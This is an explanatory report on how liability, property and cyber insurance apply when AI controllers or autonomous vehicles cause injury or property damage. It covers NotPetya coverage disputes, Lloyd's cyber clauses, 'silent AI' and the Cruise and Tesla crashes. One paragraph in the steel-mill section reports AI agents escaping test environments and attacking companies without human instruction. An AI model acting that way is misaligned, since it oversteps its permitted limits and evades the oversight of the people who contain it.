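# Insurance gaps when AI software causes physical injury or property damage

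## How insurance pays for injury and property damage

Liability insurance pays the compensation that a business owes to people it has harmed. Taft's *AI Risks*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that businesses usually hold separate policies for accidents that injure people or damage property, for professional work that fails a client, and for hacking and lost data. Harm caused by software that controls physical equipment fits none of these neatly. The failure is a technical error but the result is a burn or a wrecked building, so each insurer has some reason to think that the loss belongs to another. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes such cases more common, because firms now use programs that learned their behaviour from data to drive cars and run machinery. If no insurer pays, the victim can collect only from the firm's own assets, which may be small.

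A hypothetical accident shows who pays for what. A software firm sells an AI controller that sets how fast a warehouse charges its forklift batteries. The controller charges them too fast, and they overheat and catch fire. The fire injures a visiting delivery driver, resulting in $700,000 in damages, and causes $1.8 million in damage to the building next door.

### From the claim to the payment

The driver has no contract with the software firm's insurer, so the driver claims against the firm. The driver must show that the firm is legally liable, for instance because it was careless or its product was defective. Once a court gives judgment or the parties settle, the insurer pays on the firm's behalf. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Technology Errors and Omissions Coverage Form* (2014), a specimen policy from an American insurer, lets a victim recover directly from the insurer only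 after a judgment or a settlement the insurer has agreed to. Under the same clause, the insurer remains bound even if the firm goes bankrupt.

An insurer pays no more than the policy's limit. The Port of Seattle (2025), which runs that city's airport and seaport, asks the artists it commissions to carry a general liability policy of at least $1 million per accident and $2 million a year. A sample policy from the insurance business SES has the same limits. If the software firm bought that much cover, and the fire counts as one accident, its insurer owes at most $1 million of the $2.5 million. The firm must pay the other $1.5 million itself unless it also bought extra cover above that limit. A firm whose assets are smaller than the damages it could owe is "judgment-proof", and its victims are not paid in full.

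Liability insurance, which insurers call third-party cover, protects the holder against claims by other people. Property insurance, or first-party cover, pays for damage to the holder's own things, whoever caused it. The neighbour can collect more quickly on their own property policy, because they need to prove only that a fire damaged a building the policy covers, not that anyone was at fault.

A liability insurer usually promises both to defend the firm and to pay damages, and the promise to defend covers more claims. According to *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by the policyholder law firm Saxe Doernberger & Vita, an allegation of negligent design may oblige the insurer to defend even while it disputes that it must pay. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts forms that many US insurers adopt, and its standard cyber policy extends the defence of a covered claim to allegations that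 are "groundless, false or fraudulent". PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced* (2021) goes through that form clause by clause. If a jury clears the software firm, the insurer will have paid the firm's lawyers but will pay the driver nothing.

Lawyers' fees can reduce the money available to victims. Under the standard general liability form, the insurer pays these fees on top of the policy limit, according to InsuranceXDate, a site that summarises policy forms. The Philadelphia form and ISO's cyber form both deduct them from the limit, so a $400,000 defence under a $1 million limit leaves $600,000 for everyone the fire hurt.

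Policies also differ in which year's contract applies. An "occurrence" policy covers injury that happens during its term, even if the victim sues years later. A "claims-made" policy covers claims that arrive during its term. The Philadelphia form is claims-made and covers only errors made after a "retroactive date" printed in the policy. If the firm cancels or the insurer declines to renew, the firm gets 90 days' grace for late claims and may buy another twelve months for half the annual premium. If the fire happens in December 2026, the software firm closes in 2027 and the driver sues in 2028, an occurrence policy from 2026 still covers the claim. A claims-made policy that lapsed when the firm closed does not, even though it was in force on the day of the fire.

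### Four policies and one fire

The commercial general liability (CGL) policy is the standard US business policy for claims by outsiders. The insurer pays damages that the insured firm owes "because of" bodily injury or property damage caused by an "occurrence", which the form defines as an accident. If a software firm is liable for an accidental fire, burns count as bodily injury and a charred building as property damage, so by default its CGL insurer pays both the burned person and the building's owner.

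Because the controller was in a customer's warehouse and not on the firm's premises, the claim falls under the part of the CGL that covers products and completed work. Most US firms have their product liability cover here, and it has its own yearly limit. A firm can hold a CGL policy without this part. The SES sample lists products and completed operations as "Not Covered", which would suit a landlord but leave a software seller without cover for this fire. The CGL also excludes injuries to the firm's own employees and damage to its own product, so the insurer would not replace the controller.

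Under the CGL, electronic data "is not tangible property". ISO added this wording because some courts had blurred the line between hardware and software, and ISO never meant the form to cover anything intangible, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Comparison Of The 2007 ISO-CGL Forms With The 2013 ISO-CGL Forms* (2013). If the fire erased the warehouse's stock records, the CGL insurer would pay for the scorched server but not for the records. ISO sells a separate form for such losses, which PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015) describes.

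An exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from cover, goes further. It removes damages arising from the "loss of, loss of use of, damage to, corruption of" electronic data, or from being unable to use it. The 2013 edition adds that the exclusion "does not apply to liability for damages because of bodily injury", which helps the driver but not the neighbour. In the invented accident, the data were sound and the controller produced the wrong output. If a corrupted temperature record had caused the error, the insurer could argue that the damage to the building arose from corrupted data, and pay only the driver's claim.

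Insurers can narrow the CGL with an endorsement, a form attached to a policy that changes its terms. In *Cyber and Data*, the insurance educator Cathy Trischan describes two that affect cover for physical harm. One deletes the bodily injury exception just quoted. In her example, an electrician damages the data in a computer that runs medical equipment, a patient is hurt, and the electrician has no cover. The other, which ISO introduced in 2023, excludes harm from a "cyber incident", meaning unauthorised access, malicious code or an attack that blocks a system. In 2021 a hacker tried to raise the lye in the water supply of a town near Tampa, Florida, to a dangerous level, but an employee noticed in time. Trischan points out that a CGL with this endorsement would not have covered injuries to anyone the water had poisoned. With the same endorsement, the software firm would have no cover if a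 hacker had set the charging rate in the warehouse.

Trischan expected ISO to build the cyber exclusion into its next CGL edition. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), ISO's revised general liability forms take effect in more than thirty states on 1 April 2027, so the 2013 edition remains the usual starting point. Coverage can also depend on whether harm from software that a firm released on purpose is an "accident", whether an endorsement excludes professional services, and whether the insurer has attached ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), which removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

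A technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) policy covers a firm whose product or service fails and costs a customer money. If the controller had only shut the warehouse for a week, this policy would cover the lost business. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026), a law firm's note, says that such policies typically exclude bodily injury and property damage, and advises firms to check whether their CGL policy covers both.

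The forms vary, though. Philadelphia's excludes physical harm unless it is the "direct result of a wrongful incident", a term that includes a negligent error and a product's failure to do its job. This exception is a write-back, a clause that restores some of the cover an exclusion removes, and here it restores nearly all of it. The policy pays only after any other insurance the firm can collect, so it could pay part of the $1.5 million left unpaid above the CGL limit. Two other exclusions could still defeat the claim. One covers errors that are made and cause harm during a product's pre-release phase, and could apply if the warehouse was a test site. The other covers pollution, including smoke and fumes, and could apply if the driver was injured by breathing them.

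Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023), a policy from a San Francisco insurance seller, is narrower. It covers physical harm that the software firm's technology services directly cause, but only if the firm keeps a CGL policy of at least $1 million and "no other collectable insurance policy" applies to the claim. It might cover a worker crushed by a badly programmed robot, but probably not the warehouse fire, because exclusion G removes claims arising from "fire, smoke, explosion" and similar physical events "however caused". The exclusion is headed "Act of God", so the software firm could argue that it applies only to natural disasters, but the words "however caused" make that argument weak.

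A cyber policy covers the costs of hacking, data loss and system failure. ISO's standard form does not cover the warehouse fire. Its liability cover requires a cyber incident, a data breach, a breach of privacy rules or the spread of malicious code, and a controller that errs on its own is none of these. Even after a hack, exclusion D removes loss "attributable to bodily injury" and exclusion Q removes "physical damage to or destruction of tangible property". Some insurers add back a small amount of this cover. A 2023–24 cyber policy in the files of the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, includes $250,000 for bodily injury and property damage liability, compared with $1 million for several other items. Trischan warns that such cover is usually much narrower than the CGL's.

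The neighbour's property policy works differently because it belongs to a victim. The standard property form pays for fire damage to the building whatever the cause, apart from listed exceptions. Property insurers have been adding exceptions for hacking. *Five Big Changes Coming to ISO Commercial Lines Insurance Programs*, from ISO's parent company Verisk, announced two, on the ground that nobody had such losses in mind when ISO wrote the property forms more than thirty years earlier. A hacking exception need not exclude fire damage. Intact Insurance's *Cyber Incident Exclusion* (2021), a Canadian form, excludes loss from a cyber incident but still covers a resulting fire or explosion.

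| Policy | Who holds it | The driver's injury | The building next door | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGL, with its product liability part | Software firm | Pays, up to the limit | Pays, within the same limit | No products cover; endorsements on hacking, data, professional services or AI |
| Tech E&O | Software firm | Usually excluded | Usually excluded | A write-back for physical harm, which a fire or pollution exclusion may cancel |
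| Cyber | Software firm | Excluded | Excluded | A small sum for physical harm, usually after a hack |
| Commercial property | Neighbour | Does not apply | Pays for the building | An exclusion for hacking |

### Payers outside the firm's liability cover

Because the driver was at work, the employer's workers' compensation insurer pays regardless of fault. It covers medical treatment and part of the lost wages, commonly about two-thirds in the United States, but not pain. According to a standard endorsement in a policy on file with the City of San Diego (2024), the insurer has the right to "recover our payments from anyone liable" for the injury, though it can agree to waive that right. If it has paid $200,000 and the driver then wins $700,000 from the software firm, the insurer can take back its $200,000. A passer-by injured in the same fire would not have workers' compensation.

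Health insurance pays for treatment, except for the patient's share, and does not replace wages. In Britain and much of the European Union, a public system pays most of the medical cost. Neither covers the earnings lost when an injury ends a career early, which can be the largest part of the damages in a severe burn case.

The neighbour's property insurer does not pay the deductible or any loss above the policy's limit, and it may pay only the depreciated value of an old building. Business income lost during rebuilding needs separate cover. After paying, the insurer can take over the neighbour's claim against the software firm that caused the fire and try to recover its money. If that firm has neither insurance nor assets, the property insurer bears the loss.

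### Uninsured gaps

An uninsured gap is all or part of a loss that a firm is liable for and that none of its policies pays. The $1.5 million above the CGL limit is one, but the firm could have closed it by buying a higher limit. A higher limit cannot close gaps created by exclusions. If the software firm has a CGL policy without products cover, Embroker's tech E&O form and ISO's cyber form, the whole $2.5 million is uninsured, even though the firm has paid three premiums. Gaps can also come from delay. Saxe Doernberger & Vita describe CGL and tech E&O insurers each insisting that the other should pay the claim, and a condition like Embroker's gives the tech E&O insurer a reason to wait until the CGL dispute is over.

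The gap exists even if other people's insurers pay the victims in full, because the definition concerns the firm that owes the money. A loss for which nobody is liable is not a gap in this sense. If lightning had struck the battery store and no one was at fault, the software firm would owe nothing, and even the widest liability policy would pay no damages. The driver would have workers' compensation and health insurance, and the neighbour would have a property policy.

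Victims can find it hard to tell the two apart. A driver who cannot find out why the controller charged the batteries so hard may fail to prove that the software firm was careless, even if it was. The firm is then not legally liable, and its insurer pays only for the firm's defence.

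## NotPetya, silent cyber and the rewriting of policies

Insurers faced a similar gap in the 2010s, when hacking and software failure began to cause losses under policies written with fire, theft and collision in mind. They rewrote the policies, and the new clauses now apply to AI software that wrecks a building or a machine, although they do not mention AI. The best-known dispute of that period concerned tens of thousands of ruined computers and involved no injuries.

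### Merck and Mondelez

NotPetya was malware that spread on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, an accounting program many businesses used to send tax data to Ukraine's government. Hackers had broken into the Ukrainian company behind the program and planted a hidden entrance in its routine updates. The malware scrambled the files on each machine, left the machine unusable and displayed a ransom demand. The drugmaker Merck, based in New Jersey, had a server in Ukraine that fetched the updates automatically. According to New Jersey's appeal court in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck said factories went offline. The loss was $1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024).

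Merck claimed on its property insurance, 26 "all risks" policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Such policies cover every cause of loss they do not exclude. Merck's policies defined physical loss to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data and software, so Merck did not have to argue that data are tangible property, an argument a CGL policyholder would lose. Another clause covered income lost when computers failed, but only if the failure was the direct result of "a malicious act" aimed at Merck, so it would not have covered a software fault.

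The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and eighteen days later most of the insurers refused to pay. Many settled over the next few years. Eight were still disputing the claim when the appeal court heard the case, with $699,475,000 at issue, just under forty per cent of the cover.

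The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, writing that insurers knew cyberattacks had become common yet "did nothing to change the language" of the exclusion. The appeal judges agreed in May 2023. In New Jersey, a policyholder must show that a loss falls within the policy, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts there read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit but argued that "hostile" covered any government act showing "ill will or a desire to harm". The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action.

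The judges tested that reading against older cases. Courts had applied war exclusions to veterans' claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide the United States used in Vietnam, and to a milk plant near Saigon that burned after an aircraft dropped a parachute flare. In 1922 a court had ruled that bad navigation caused a collision between merchant ships in a wartime convoy, so the war-risk policy did not cover the loss. The judges found an attack on a commercial accounting program too remote from any military aim for the exclusion to apply, whoever was behind it. They declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might apply to.

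The state's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to review that ruling, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). On 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, the parties settled on confidential terms.

Mondelez, the snack company, lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to the same malware and claimed more than $100 million from its property insurer, Zurich American. According to Ferland's *Cyber Insurance*, Mondelez alleged that the policy covered damage to data and software, including damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". Zurich refused the claim under an almost identical war exclusion. Mondelez alleged that Zurich then withdrew the refusal and promised a partial payment of $10 million, but never paid it and raised new objections in October 2018. Mondelez sued in Illinois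 that month. The case went to trial, but *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reported a settlement on 27 October 2022, the day the two-week trial was due to end. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*.

Both policies expressly covered damage to software, so neither was silent about malware. It was unclear whether an exclusion whose wording dated from the 1950s applied to a state's hackers. Many other policies had a larger gap because they covered fire, collision or injury without mentioning computers as a cause.

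### The order to exclude or affirm

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a cause of loss, so the policy may cover it. Cover is "affirmative" when the policy explicitly includes the cause. A warehouse policy that covers fire without mentioning hacking gives silent cover for a fire that a hacker starts. The insurer probably owes the money, but it based the premium on past fires from causes such as bad wiring and careless smoking. One piece of malware could also start many fires in the same week. Insurers call simultaneous losses from one cause "accumulation", and they fear it because they rely on premiums from policyholders without losses to pay the claims of those with losses.

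The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers' financial soundness, set out its expectations on silent cyber in July 2017. This was only weeks after NotPetya, so its concern probably predated the attack. It surveyed insurers the following year. In *Cyber underwriting risk*, Sweeney (2019), the PRA's director of insurance supervision, reported the results to chief executives. For property, marine, aviation and transport policies, insurers' estimates of their silent exposure ranged from zero to the full limits. Some thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major natural catastrophe in the United States. Sweeney also found that claims departments had trouble telling when a claim under an ordinary policy had a cyber cause.

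Sweeney wanted each insurer to produce a plan by mid-2019 for reducing its unintended exposure. The PRA was worried about insurers' solvency, and an insurer could address that concern either by excluding the risk or by covering and pricing it.

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where separate groups of underwriters sell insurance under common rules, responded to this pressure by requiring every policy to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), issued as Market Bulletin Y5258 on 4 July 2019, set out the rule, which took effect in phases. It applied to first-party property damage policies starting on or after 1 January 2020. Liability policies and treaty reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover whole portfolios of policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. Where local law prevented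 a change of wording, underwriters had to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when adding up their exposure.

Dunn's definition of cyber risk included malicious acts and "accidental acts or omissions", whether or not the damaged asset was tangible. A reform that people associate with a malware attack therefore also applied to ordinary software mistakes. Lloyd's let each underwriter decide whether to cover or exclude them.

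### From viruses to errors

The London market already had cyber clauses, but they dealt mainly with attacks and viruses. Marine insurers had relied for decades on CL380, a short exclusion with several undefined terms. According to BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a broker's guide, the main doubt about CL380 was whether it excluded accidental events or only attacks. Insurers had told the PRA that their silent exposure on energy business was low, mainly because of CL380. If it excludes only attacks, it would not have protected them when a rig's own software failed.

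Property insurers had used two clauses, NMA 2914 and NMA 2915, since January 2001. Both excluded losses from a computer virus, whether introduced maliciously or accidentally, but still covered any resulting fire or explosion. For lost data, NMA 2914 covered the cost of reproducing it from any reasonable source, up to a sub-limit (a cap lower than the policy's overall limit), while NMA 2915 covered only the cost of restoring the policyholder's own back-ups, without a sub-limit. As BMS describes them, neither exclusion would apply to a controller that makes a bad decision when no virus is present.

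The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents Lloyd's underwriters, published replacement clauses in November 2019. It described them as "purely illustrative" in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019), so underwriters could use them, change them or write their own. *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (Seaman, 2020) reproduces the two property clauses, LMA 5400 and LMA 5401.

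LMA 5400 begins by excluding any "Cyber Loss", which means loss that a "Cyber Act" or a "Cyber Incident" directly or indirectly causes. A Cyber Act is an "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving access to or use of a computer system. A Cyber Incident is "any error or omission" in using or operating a computer system, or the system's partial or total failure. The definition of a computer system includes software, cloud services and microcontrollers, whoever owns them, so it covers an AI model that runs on a supplier's servers. The exclusion also applies "regardless of any other cause", so a policyholder cannot recover by showing that something else, such as a worn valve, contributed to the loss.

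A write-back then restores cover for physical damage from "any ensuing fire or explosion which directly results from a Cyber Incident", unless a Cyber Act caused the incident. A factory fire is therefore covered if a software error caused it but not if a hack did. Other damage, such as a burst pipe or a crushed machine, stays excluded in both cases. Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage*, another broker's guide, adds that the clause excludes related business interruption and machinery breakdown.

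LMA 5401 uses the same exclusion and has no write-back for fire. It also removes cover for data destroyed in an ordinary fire or storm.

Policyholders ended up worse off than before for fires started by hackers, because the 2001 clauses had covered fire and explosion even when a malicious virus caused them. BMS warned its clients of this gap. The LMA's marine clauses take the opposite approach. LMA 5403 keeps cover for a cyberattack connected with war but not for an operating error. In BMS's example, if a ship's weapon goes off, the policy covers the damage when an intruder in the control system fired it, but not when the computer system made an operating error.

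These clauses remain in use. The March 2026 version of the LMA's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2025) still lists LMA 5400 and 5401 for property, engineering and power generation, and CL380 for marine war and terrorism policies. According to Lockton, insurers that write their own wording usually exclude at least as much as LMA 5400 does.

### One furnace, with an attacker and without

In 2014 Germany's cybersecurity agency reported an attack on a steel mill. According to BMS, the attackers took over the mill's industrial control systems, and the mill lost control of its blast furnaces. The published account described "massive damage to the plant" but gave few details of its scale.

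Suppose a similar mill suffers €50 million of physical damage. The furnace accounts for €35 million, because its lining cracks and the iron sets solid inside. A fire that spreads to the next hall causes the other €15 million. The mill also loses €20 million of production. Its property policy has a high enough limit, and no exclusion applies apart from the cyber clause. In one version, an attacker plants a virus in the control software. In the other, there is no attack, and an AI controller that the mill bought to save fuel sets the furnace too hot.

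| Cyber clause in the mill's property policy | Attacker plants a virus | AI controller malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| NMA 2915 (2001) | €15 million, for the fire | €50 million |
| LMA 5400 (2019) | Nothing | €15 million, for the fire |
| LMA 5401 (2019) | Nothing | Nothing |

The insurer could dispute even the €15 million in the middle row. It could argue that heat inside a furnace is not a "fire", and that only the blaze in the next hall counts. It could also argue that escaping iron, rather than flames, caused part of the damage in the hall.

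The mill's cyber policy would do little to pay for the furnace. The *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2026) from VMIA, a public insurer in the Australian state of Victoria, mainly covers incident response, lost income, extortion, data recovery and liability. None of its main headings is for damaged equipment, which ISO's cyber form excludes outright. After the attack, the mill could recover the cost of investigating and cleaning its systems, and perhaps the lost production. Under either LMA clause, it would bear the whole €50 million of physical damage itself.

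The mill may not collect even for the lost production. Cyber cover often depends on terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). The mill gave the controller its permissions, so nobody gained unauthorised access. A policy that also covers system failure might pay for the lost production, but a mill whose cyber policy requires a breach and whose property policy includes LMA 5401 would collect nothing of the €70 million.

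An AI controller can run as its developers built it and still choose a damaging setting, for instance because it learned from furnaces of a different design. In that case, the mill could also argue that nothing failed and nobody made an error, so there was no Cyber Incident and the property policy covers the full €50 million. The insurer would reply that overheating a furnace is an error in operating a computer system, whether a person or software chose the temperature. A court that reads exclusions as narrowly as New Jersey's might well accept the mill's argument.

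To claim under a cyber policy that covers system failure, the mill would have to argue the opposite, that the controller did fail. Morgan Lewis counts such cases, in which a system works as designed but makes an expensive decision, among the harder ones to place in any policy. The International Underwriting Association (IUA), a trade body for London insurers outside Lloyd's, published an absolute exclusion that applies even without an error. In the text Seaman reproduces, it excludes any loss caused by "the use or operation of any Computer System".

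AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own after an initial instruction, can make it hard to tell an attack from a malfunction. Carrier Management (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. Nobody reported damage, but insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began to review their cyber wordings. If such an agent broke into the mill's controls, the mill's insurer could call the break-in a Cyber Act. The definition lists "unauthorised, malicious or criminal" as alternatives, so an unauthorised act qualifies even if nobody meant harm. The mill would then lose its fire cover under LMA 5400. If the mill's own agent did the same damage with a valid login, the event would be a Cyber Incident at most, and the mill would keep its fire cover.

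A mill that knew about these gaps could buy cover for them. BMS described three options on sale in 2020:

- Affirmative cover for physical damage within a cyber policy. This was the most dependable and the most expensive, and not many cyber insurers offered it.
- A separate write-back policy, which covers what the new exclusions removed. Such policies usually excluded accidents, so they would pay for the hacked furnace and not for the one that the AI controller wrecked.
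- A cyber policy that "drops down" when the property insurer refuses a claim because of a cyber exclusion. It cost less, but the mill had to wait for the refusal before it could collect.

The attacked mill might also have terrorism and sabotage insurance. Two clauses in the LMA's *Guidance Note LMA5668 and LMA5669* (2025) cover physical damage from terrorism or sabotage by cyber means, up to a sub-limit. They would not cover damage from a malfunction, which is neither terrorism nor sabotage.

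The mill can also claim against the supplier of the controller, whose liability policy comes under a different set of clauses. One of the LMA's forms for Canadian liability policies, *Cyber and Data Limited Exclusion 2* (2025), excludes cyber losses but writes back cover for third-party bodily injury and damage to tangible property. This write-back applies to both attacks and malfunctions, and it isn't limited to fire damage. If the supplier's policy had this form and the mill proved the supplier liable, the insurer would owe the mill for the furnace as well as the hall, up to the limit. It would also pay an injured visitor, though not for purely mental injury. The LMA's *Cyber and Data Total Exclusion Endorsement* (2025) has no such write-back. A supplier with that form would have to pay from its own assets, and if it couldn't, the mill would bear the loss.

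### Silent AI

Silent AI is the AI counterpart of silent cyber. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a loss involving AI that falls under a policy whose wording does not clearly address AI, either as a cause of loss or as an exclusion.

Property policies with the LMA clauses are not silent in this sense. Their definition of a computer system is broad enough to include a trained model, so the policy already excluded the furnace loss, except for fire, before anyone drafted an AI exclusion. Tom Hughes, the IUA's director of underwriting, similarly said that the usual definitions of computer systems in cyber wordings are "certain [to] encompass generative AI" (Insurance Times, 2026).

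A September 2026 report from AIUC, a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, found silent AI exposure concentrated in cyber, directors' and officers', CGL and tech E&O policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC gains if buyers distrust their existing cover, although insurers, brokers and academics were among the report's co-authors. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, gives a similar list and adds professional indemnity and public liability.

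Silent cyber usually raised one question, whether a cyber event lay behind an ordinary loss. Leung and colleagues argue that AI raises a harder one, because AI can play four different parts in a loss. The steel mill can illustrate all of them:

- **Cause.** The AI controller overheats the furnace.
- **Tool.** A hacker uses AI to write the malware that wrecks it. For insurance purposes this is a cyberattack, and the cyber clauses apply as they would to any other.
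- **Failed product.** The supplier sold a controller that did not work, and the mill claims under the supplier's product liability cover.
- **Background.** A manager had used AI to draw up the rota on the day a tired operator opened the wrong valve.

The parts overlap because the same controller is the cause of loss for the mill's property insurer and the failed product for the supplier's CGL insurer. An exclusion for harm "arising out of" AI clearly applies to the first case and could be stretched to the last, which most people would call human error.

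Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see where the market stood. They relied on what insurers say publicly and caution that their results do not predict whether a claim would succeed. The study also contains little about physical harm. Its threats come largely from catalogues of software security risks, and the six existing types of policy it examines for silent cover do not include property insurance or the CGL.

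Some in the industry doubt that the remedy for silent cyber will work for AI. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) argues that cyber losses come from distinct events, such as a data breach, while AI output becomes part of a company's own conduct, such as the advice it gives or the people it hires. Bill Pieroni, of the software firm DXC, told the magazine that with silent cyber "you could wall that off". This objection is good for bad advice or biased hiring but weaker for physical harm, because a wrecked furnace is as distinct an event as a data breach and an insurer can exclude it in much the same way.

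The magazine's sources also expected AI losses to surface gradually, without a single shock like NotPetya to expose them across the market. Leung and colleagues think a shock is possible, since many businesses depend on a few underlying models and one fault could affect them all. Regulation Tomorrow and a report by the cyber risk firm Kynd, quoted in Insurance Times, raise the same concern. Each view could be right for a different kind of loss. A chatbot's mistakes would reach insurers one claim at a time, whereas a faulty update to a controller used by forty mills could damage forty furnaces in one night.

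Insurers are also under less pressure to clarify their AI cover than they were with cyber. In 2019 Lloyd's ordered its underwriters to state whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses. In June 2026 David Powell, head of technical underwriting at the Lloyd's Market Association, told Insurance Insider that the association was still "waiting for an instruction from a market" before drafting anything on AI. American insurers had filed AI exclusions by then, but the magazine's sources seldom saw anyone use them, partly because competition made insurers reluctant to reduce cover.

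The two episodes also differ in what policyholders could buy instead. A company that lost cyber cover under its property policy in 2020 could turn to an established cyber market, which Munich Re, cited by Morgan Lewis, valued at nearly $15 billion in 2025. When insurers introduced AI exclusions, no mature AI policy was available. Only a few insurers sold AI cover, and Pieroni projected premiums of $1 billion by 2029. The difference is smaller for physical damage. The cyber market of 2020 covered lost data and ransom payments, but BMS found that cover for damage to plant was uncommon.

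Clear policy wording helps only if someone identifies the cause of the damage. *AI agents could create an 'invisible cyber' challenge for insurers* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reported that Verisk warned in September 2026 of "invisible cyber", where insurers might fail to recognise that physical damage had a digital cause. At the steel mill, an investigator would find a cracked lining and might put it down to age. The insurer would then pay the full €50 million as ordinary damage, despite an exclusion that removed most or all of the cover. Sweeney found much the same weakness in claims departments in 2019, before AI controllers were a concern. Insurers also cannot price losses they do not recognise, so a mill with a dangerous controller pays the same premium as a mill with a safe one.

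Morgan Lewis advises companies to preserve logs of an autonomous system's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. The mill could use those logs to prove the supplier's liability, but the property insurer could also use them as evidence for refusing the mill's claim. If the supplier has no insurance and few assets, the mill would lose more from the refusal than it could recover from the supplier, so it would have a reason to keep poor records of what its software does.

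## Automated cars: Cruise, Tesla and compulsory motor insurance

The steel mill's owners could decide whether to insure against a faulty controller, but car owners have less choice. Nearly every American state, Britain and all EU countries require motor liability insurance, so that a victim can collect from an insurer when the driver has no money. The requirement also makes drivers pay in advance for some of the risk they create.

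A motor policy covers its holder's liability for harm from owning or using the car, and the usual wording applies whether a person or software is driving. The standard commercial general liability (CGL) policy excludes harm from cars that the policyholder owns or operates, so a robotaxi company needs motor cover for its fleet. A carmaker no longer owns the cars it has sold, and a claim that one was defective goes to its product liability cover.

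A motor insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If the software steers into a cyclist and the car's owner was not careless, the owner's insurer may owe nothing. To be compensated, the cyclist then has to prove that the maker sold a defective car, which takes engineers, access to the car's data and often years in court.

The amount of cover that the law demands also varies enormously.

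| Who must buy it | Minimum for injuries | Minimum for property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in California, until the end of 2024 | $15,000 a person, $30,000 an accident | $5,000 |
| Drivers in California, since January 2025 | $30,000 a person, $60,000 an accident | $15,000 |
| Most drivers in Florida in 2019 | No liability cover; $10,000 of no-fault cover, mainly for the policyholder's own household | $10,000 |
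| Drivers in the EU | €6.45 million an accident, or €1.3 million a victim | €1.3 million |
| Drivers in Britain | Unlimited | £1.2 million |
| Firms that test or run driverless cars in California | $5 million for all harm together | Within the same $5 million |

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car and pulled the taxi out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

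Even if police had found the Nissan's driver at once, an insurer that had sold just California's compulsory minimum cover would have owed her only $15,000. If she had her own car policy, it might have included cover for injuries caused by uninsured drivers, which California insurers must offer but customers can refuse.

That left the woman to seek compensation from Cruise. Before a company tests driverless cars on public roads, California requires it to prove that it can pay $5 million in damages, by showing an insurance policy, a bond or its own assets. Cruise settled with the woman, and press reports in May 2024 put the sum at between $8 million and $12 million. Neither side published the terms or said how much of the money came from an insurer.

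The settlement was therefore $3 million to $7 million more than California required Cruise to be able to pay. The difference did not matter to the victim, because General Motors had put billions into Cruise and could afford the extra. If Cruise had been a start-up with a $5 million policy and no rich parent company, she would probably have had to settle for about $5 million. The requirement also does not increase with the size of the fleet. Cruise recalled 950 cars after the crash, so the $5 million requirement came to about $5,300 per car.

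Other results of the crash cost Cruise more than the settlement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, having concluded that Cruise had not at first disclosed that its car had dragged the victim. Federal authorities imposed penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over its reporting, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Liability insurance does not replace a lost permit, so a robotaxi company that depends on a regulator's permission has a strong reason to prevent such crashes, even if an insurer would pay the victim's whole claim.

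### Benavides v. Tesla

In the second crash, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps the car's distance from traffic while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The speed limit was 45, according to the Miami Herald. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

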